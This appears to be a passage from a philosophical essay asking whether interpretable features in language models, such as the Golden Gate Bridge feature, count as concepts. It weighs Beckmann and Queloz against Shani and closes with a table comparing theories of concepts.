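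A model might therefore pass every test for having the concept even though no single unit corresponds to it. Gemma, for example, can spell "short" although its supposed S detector doesn't activate on that word. A model might also fail such tests despite having a unit that responds to dogs and only dogs, if it uses that unit only to choose the next word after "guide".

One experiment could connect the two kinds of evidence. A researcher would tell a model that dogs have the T9 hormone, suppress the model's dog features, and ask whether a beagle has the hormone. If the model no longer applied the fact to the beagle but still applied facts about ships to a ferry, the dog features would have contributed to a general inference about dogs. If the model still made the inference, it must have done so by other means, and those features shouldn't be called the concept of a dog, however well they matched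 the photographs.

### Is this conceptual understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz think that features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge already amount to a form of conceptual understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections. A concept connects the many ways one thing can appear, and a feature does this when it responds to a name, a description and a photograph of the same bridge. They add that the feature must be specific to the bridge and must affect what the model does.

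One of their examples is a feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiling face and to computer code that draws eyes. Another feature, labelled "transit infrastructure", responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. As with the child who calls a fox a dog, the response to wormholes could be a mistake, or it could be evidence that the feature stands for any means of getting from one place to another. We can't tell which inputs belong to the concept just from the fact that the feature unifies them.

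Beckmann and Queloz recognise that a concept must have correct and incorrect uses. They mention that the steered Sonnet wrongly applied the bridge's name to itself, and they suggest that the standard for correct use could come from other people's judgement or from a function that the state acquired in training. Either could explain why Sonnet's sentence was false. But an error caused by steering is less informative than one the model makes on its own, as the child does.

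The main difficulty is that Beckmann and Queloz's conditions for this first kind of understanding may be too easy to meet. The frog's fly detector arguably meets them, yet few people would say that the frog has conceptual understanding of flies. They can correctly reply that the bridge feature unifies far more varied inputs. But that is a difference of degree, and it leaves out what the frog most obviously lacks, which is the ability to use the same state in different thoughts.

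Beckmann and Queloz do cover that ability, but under their second kind of understanding, in which a model connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. On Evans's view, this can't be an optional second stage, because a state that never enters into such thoughts isn't a concept. The swapping experiments therefore support Beckmann and Queloz's conclusion better than the bridge feature does on its own. Their claim is also more modest than the word "understanding" suggests. They call features functionally analogous to human concepts, and they stress that models use many different mechanisms side by side, some of them shallow.

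Shani, by contrast, writes that recovered features "fall far short of human concepts". Following Murphy, Shani takes a concept to be a mental representation that lets people sort things, generalise and communicate, and that remains stable from one encounter to the next and from one person to another. Shani argues that recovered features are unstable because an autoencoder's units depend on the random seed.

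That evidence counts against treating each unit as a concept, but it counts less against the model, because the seed is the autoencoder's, not the model's. Stability across individuals is also a strange condition for *having* a concept. It explains how people communicate, but a child whose idea of a dog differs from everyone else's still has an idea of something. Two people could also share a concept while storing it in different brain cells.

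Shani is more justified in asking how to tell a concept from a mere correlate. Most of the views above give part of an answer, and a feature can meet one view's requirement but fail another's. The table lists what each view requires, whether the view explains reference, and how well network features meet the requirement.

| View | What having a concept requires | Does it fix reference? | What features show |
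|---|---|---|---|
| Ogden and Richards's simple idea | a disposition formed by past occasions | partly; the respects of similarity stay open | many features qualify if training counts as experience |
| Definitions | knowing conditions that all and only members meet | only if the parts already refer | little sign of definitions for kinds such as dogs |
| Prototypes and exemplars | sorting by similarity to typical or remembered cases | no | graded responses, but the results depend on the measure and some units miss typical cases |
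| Theories | knowledge that explains which properties matter | partly, where members share a hidden nature | whole models draw some of the right inferences; no clear link to particular features |
| Fodor | a lawful relation to the property, and a place in thoughts | yes | features with many routes to one thing are the best candidates |
| Evans | free recombination of the parts of thoughts | no | swaps work for states and capitals, over a narrow range |
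| Peacocke | finding certain judgements or inferences compelling | yes, through what makes them correct | Othello-GPT makes suitable transitions, but may not judge anything |
| Machery | no single requirement | no; he treats it as a separate question | different features may meet different psychological requirements |
| Shea | combining ideas freely and calling on special-purpose systems | no; it needs a theory of content | representations in a global workspace are the best candidates |
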